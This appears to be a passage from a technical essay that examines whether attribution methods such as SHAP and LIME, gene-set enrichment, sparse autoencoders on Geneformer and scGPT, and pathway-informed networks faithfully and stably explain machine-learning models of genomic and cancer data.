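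$$PG = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{m=1}^{G}\frac{\max\bigl(f(x)-f(\tilde x_m),\,0\bigr)}{f(x)}$$

*G* is the number of features, *f(x)* is the score for the example's true class, and *x̃<sub>m</sub>* is the same example with *m* features masked. The post with only "collie" and "leash" scores 0.9, and its score falls to 0.7 without "collie", 0.8 without "leash" and 0.5 without either. The average gap is 0.33 when "collie" is masked first and 0.28 when "leash" is masked first. As expected, the gap is larger when the word with the higher attribution is masked first.

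Such tests give mixed results on real models. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026) applied one to models that predict whether a cancer will spread, and concluded that SHAP was at least moderately faithful. For the breast cancer model, however, masking the highest-ranked features first changed the prediction at almost the same point as masking the lowest-ranked first, so the test gives little support to SHAP's ranking for that model.

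In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) tested five other attribution methods on three models that predict whether a particular protein binds to a given DNA sequence. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. The most similar pair shared about 13 of their top 20 positions. For two of the five proteins, SP1 and TBP, masking the top positions hardly lowered the prediction, whichever method ranked them.

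Zhou and colleagues take this to suggest that no method found what drives those predictions. But the predictions may not depend on a small set of positions. SP1 binds in stretches rich in the DNA letters G and C, and TBP in stretches rich in A and T. If a model relies on the overall mix of letters, losing a few positions would barely change its predictions, so even a perfect ranking would fail this test.

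The result also depends on what replaces a masked feature. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) found that attribution methods tend to score better on faithfulness measures that handle missing features the same way. The forum classifier's SHAP values treat unknown words as deleted, so they should score better when the test deletes words than when it replaces them with words from other posts.

González explains that SHAP measures how far a fitted model's output moves when a feature changes, while removing the feature and retraining measures whether a new model can perform well without it. If we removed "dog" and retrained the forum classifier, it might do just as well using "puppy", but the original attribution for "dog" would still have been correct.

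Training a new model on only the top features is no better a test of faithfulness. In cancer data, Bontonou and colleagues found that a few top-ranked genes were enough for good classification, but that larger sets of lower-ranked genes did about as well. Good accuracy from the top genes shows that they carry enough information for the task, but not that the original model used them.

Researchers rarely compare methods. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract data from 3,575 papers on explaining genomic models and found that 86% used a single method. Nearly half checked the explanations by eye.

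### Equally accurate models with different genes

A faithful attribution describes one model, and another model may perform the same task using different features. Bensmail's 10,000 logistic regressions of tumour and normal tissue show how much these features can differ. In each of the 100 splits, the strongly and weakly penalised models learned from the same patients. Mean accuracy was 98.4% overall, and the strongly penalised models were more accurate by 0.21 percentage points. The table shows how often four genes were in the top 50 in each group of models.

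| Gene | Strongly penalised models | Weakly penalised models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HMGCS2 | 73 of 100 splits | 0 |
| CLDN8 | 100 | 27 |
| CCK | 2 | 87 |
| MMP13 | 100 | 100 |

These counts come from LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model around each prediction. With SHAP, the explanations also changed gradually as the penalty changed. Someone who tried only weak penalties would never report HMGCS2 and could not tell from the accuracy figures that anything was missing.

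Averaging over many models does not solve this. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each averaged the attributions of 100 models over a range of penalties and reported the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 was in none of the 50 reports when the range was conventional, but in more than 80% of them when it was centred on stronger penalties. In 43 of the 50 reports from the conventional range, the list also combined the genes typical of strong and weak penalties more fully than any of the averaged models did. An enrichment test on such a list describes a mixture that may not match any one model.

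The rebuilt classifier of radiation resistance was far less stable. The averaged list of 50 genes (not the list in the original publication) shared at most 23 genes with the top 50 of any single refit, and none of its genes was in the top 50 of all 20 refits.

The differences between the gene lists came from refitting the model rather than from the choice of patients. When Bensmail explained the same refit on two separate groups of 40 patients, the two lists shared about 47 of 50 genes. When the explanations used two different refits and the same 40 patients, the lists shared about ten.

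Correlated genes may explain the disagreement, since a model can often use one in place of another. Duplicating an informative signal in artificial data produced the same kind of disagreement, but Bensmail did not establish that correlated genes caused it in the real data. Not every kind of model is unstable, since gradient-boosted trees trained on the tumour data with different random seeds gave nearly identical explanations.

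How much stability matters depends on the claim. A logistic regression with a fixed penalty and fixed data has only one solution, so an auditor can describe a single deployed model accurately without considering what other models would do. Claims about tumours, or about what classifiers of this kind generally learn, require stability.

### Whether terms are more stable than genes

One argument for enrichment analysis is that it makes up for unstable lists. Zhao and colleagues summarise SHAP rankings as pathways because, they say, lists of single genes are unstable and hard to interpret. Two models' lists might contain different genes from the same pathway, just as one forum classifier's list might contain "collie" and another's "beagle".

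Drier and Domany (2011), in *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer*, tested whether two prominent lists of genes for predicting the course of breast cancer reflect the same biological processes. Defenders of such lists had claimed that they do, even though the lists have few if any genes in common. After correcting for the nested structure of the ontology, Drier and Domany found significant agreement on only one process, cell proliferation.

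The lung cancer comparison by Subramanian and colleagues was more encouraging, but it used a lenient cut-off. Bensmail's tests found almost no significant terms for either group of models, so they cannot settle the question. In Bontonou and colleagues' cancer data, some processes were enriched under only one way of ranking the genes.

Terms can be more stable than genes, but it is not safe to assume this. It would be better to repeat the whole analysis on several refitted models and report how often each term is enriched.

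### Two meanings of "uses the concept"

Even if the attributions are faithful, the 50 words are stable and "mammal" is clearly over-represented, the claim that the classifier relies on mammals could mean two things. The weak version is that the classifier's decisions depend heavily on words that name mammals. The strong version is that something inside the model represents mammals as a category and affects the output.

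If the forum classifier is a logistic regression, the strong version is false regardless of the test result, because the model only adds up the weights of individual words. It might give "goat" no weight, even though a goat is a mammal. The selected mammal words also belong to other categories, such as animals or things found at home, and nothing in the model makes "mammal" the right one.

A deep network could satisfy the strong version because its hidden layers combine many inputs before the output. Testing whether it does requires looking inside the network.

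### Sparse autoencoders and the labels on their components

A hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can store more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to recover these directions.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, applied the method to Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on the gene activity of tens of millions of cells. At each of its 18 layers, Geneformer represents every gene in a cell as 1,152 numbers. The autoencoder for a layer works in three steps:

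1. Subtract the average from the 1,152 numbers and multiply the result by a learned matrix to get 4,608 activations.
2. Keep the 32 largest activations and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining activation by its own learned direction, and add these up to reconstruct the original numbers.

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error. Only 32 directions are available at a time, so each tends to specialise. Papers usually call the 4,608 activations and their directions "features", but "components" avoids confusion with the model's inputs.

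Kendiukhov labelled each component by testing the 20 genes that activated it most for over-representation in five databases. This gave at least one significant label to 52.4% of Geneformer's 82,525 components and 31.0% of scGPT's 24,527. If the correction for multiple tests was applied to each component separately, random genes would have given labels to at most about 5% of components, so most of the labels probably reflect a real pattern. But the methods section does not state which genes the top 20 were compared with. If they were compared with the whole genome, some labels may only reflect which genes are active in the cells.

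A label describes which genes activate a component, but not what the component does. To test what components do, Kendiukhov took 50 components with many labels at Geneformer's twelfth layer, switched them off one at a time and ran the remaining layers. A component's specificity is the average change in output for genes under its label divided by the average change for all other genes.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
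| --- | --- | --- |
| Components switched off | 50 | 50 |
| Median specificity | 2.36 | 0.98 |
| Specificity above 2 | 30 | 0 |

In Geneformer, the effect was typically more than twice as large on the labelled genes as on other genes, and 114.5 times as large for one component. In scGPT there was no difference. Kendiukhov attributes this to flawed inputs, because the original activity levels were missing and the test gave every gene the same value.

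The Geneformer result is some evidence for the strong version, but part of it may be an artifact of the method. A component gets its label from the genes that activate it most, and switching it off affects those same genes most directly. The ratio could therefore exceed 1 even if the label were only one of many possible descriptions of those genes. A stricter test would compare the labelled genes with other genes that activate the component equally strongly.

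Kendiukhov also tested whether the components reflect how genes control one another, using cells in which researchers had turned down one gene at a time. At least one component responded to the change for 92 of the 100 genes. Of the 100 genes, 48 were transcription factors, which switch other genes on or off. Only three of the 48 produced a response that matched the factor's known targets.

An autoencoder trained on more varied tissue raised the number to five, but none of the original three was among them. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by accident, two or three would pass, so these successes could easily be luck. The test was also not very sensitive, because the database of known targets is incomplete and on average only 2.5 components responded to each gene. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together and which belong to the same pathway,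 but very little about which gene regulates which. A pathway label on a component therefore does not show that the model represents how the pathway works.

Labels are also a poor guide to which components matter. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, a companion study from 2026, Kendiukhov switched off each of 4,065 components at one layer and counted how many components in three later layers changed. Eight of the 20 most connected components (40%) had no label. Kendiukhov sees this as a sign of annotation bias in earlier work that traced only labelled components, but about 46% of all 4,065 had no label, so unlabelled components were not unusually common among the top 20. A summary of only the labelled components would still leave out eight of the 20, including the third most connected.

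Such interventions can also be used to check SHAP values. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 autoencoder components with the effects of changing those components. The sizes of the SHAP values and the effects had a correlation of 0.26 in a linear setting and 0.28 with a small neural network. SHAP had no significant correlation with the direction of the effect in either setting, although the classifier's own weights predicted the direction fairly well in the linear setting (0.41). The study used SHAP for a different purpose than explaining a gene classifier, but its results are a reason for caution with signed rankings, which depend on the direction being right.

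### Networks with pathways built in

Researchers can build concepts into a network instead of searching for them after training. In a pathway-informed network, a gene connects to a hidden unit only if the gene is annotated to that unit's pathway. Each unit is therefore labeled with a pathway from the start, and a large attribution for the "DNA repair" unit looks like direct evidence that the model uses DNA repair.

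In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pathways contribute anything. They compared 15 pathway-based networks with versions that had about as few connections, but placed at random instead of according to the annotations. The random versions performed at least as well in every case and significantly better in three. The benefit of the pathways seems to come from having few connections, which makes a network easier to train on small data sets.

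The versions with random pathways also found known disease genes. In the DeepKEGG network, 21 of the 100 most important features had known links to tumours when the pathways were real, and 20 did when the pathways were random. In two other networks, the correlations between the feature rankings of the real and random versions were 0.4 and 0.56.

The original networks may still use their pathway units, since each network has to pass its information through whatever units it has. The "DNA repair" unit, for example, may well affect the output. But a unit with the same role and a random set of genes would have worked just as well, so the unit's name explains little about why it helps. The DeepKEGG result also shows that a model can rank known disease genes highly without any built-in knowledge of biology.

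### Agreement with known biology

Known genes and pathways are tempting as a test of explanations because they are easy to look up. Serna-Aguilera, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, turn this into a score for networks that predict the traits of thale cress, a small plant, from its gene activity. Before running any model, they chose the GO terms relevant to each trait. They then ran an enrichment test on the *k* genes with the highest SHAP values and calculated the recall:

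$$\text{BER@}k = \frac{|T_{\text{enriched}} \cap T_{\text{relevant}}|}{|T_{\text{relevant}}|}$$

BER stands for biological explanation recall. If four terms are relevant and the test finds one of them, the score is 0.25. Extra terms carry no penalty, so a method that reported every term would score 1.

Networks that link genes with the same GO term scored highest. For one measure of photosynthesis and the top 500 genes, they recovered 12% of the relevant terms, compared with 7% for networks built from co-expression and 6% for plain networks. Serna-Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the structure built into a network determines whether its explanations make biological sense.

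That may be true, but it does not make the explanations more faithful. A network that mixes information among genes with the same GO term will probably spread its attributions over them too, which makes GO terms easier to recover. The data are also limited, since only 23 plants had complete measurements and the 12% has a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The prediction errors of these networks were all close to 1. If the traits were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as these values suggest, always predicting the average would have worked about as well, so even the network with the best recall apparently predicted very little.

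An unfaithful explanation can have higher recall than a faithful one. Suppose the forum classifier relies only on the word "leash", and we have decided in advance that "mammal" and "pet supplies" are the relevant terms. If the explanation faithfully lists "leash", the enrichment analysis finds no significant term and recall is zero. Recall would be 1 if a faulty attribution method listed ten mammals and ten pet supplies instead.

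In their 2023 simulations, Bontonou and colleagues tested faithfulness by masking and separately scored how well the explanations found the planted genes. Zhou and colleagues made the same distinction with DNA. For SP1 and TBP, the positions with high attributions rarely overlapped with the known binding sites. Such attributions don't help find binding sites, but they could accurately describe a model that relies on the mix of DNA letters.

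### Terms as summaries

The best defence of enriched terms is that they can summarise the top words without describing a mechanism. "Mammal" can be a good summary even if nothing inside the classifier corresponds to it, much as an average can summarise numbers without being one of them.

An enriched term can also suggest a useful check. If most of a tumour classifier's top genes are antibody genes, researchers can test whether it is detecting immune cells in the sample instead of the tumour itself. This only requires that the term describes the genes correctly and that the model actually uses them.

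This defence supports only the weak version of the claim. It fails when someone uses the term to predict how the model will classify other inputs, for example by expecting the forum classifier to recognise a post about goats.

Researchers can test the weak version by masking every feature under the term at once. For the forum classifier, we would delete all 40 mammal words from the "pets" posts and compare the drop in the score with the drop from deleting random groups of 40 words that occur equally often. If the score falls by 0.15 on average for the mammal words and by no more than 0.04 for any random group, the classifier depends on the mammal words as a group. Deleting smaller groups would show whether "mammal" is too broad. If deleting only the 12 canine words lowers the score by 0.14, and deleting only the other 28 lowers it by 0.01, "canine" is the better summary.
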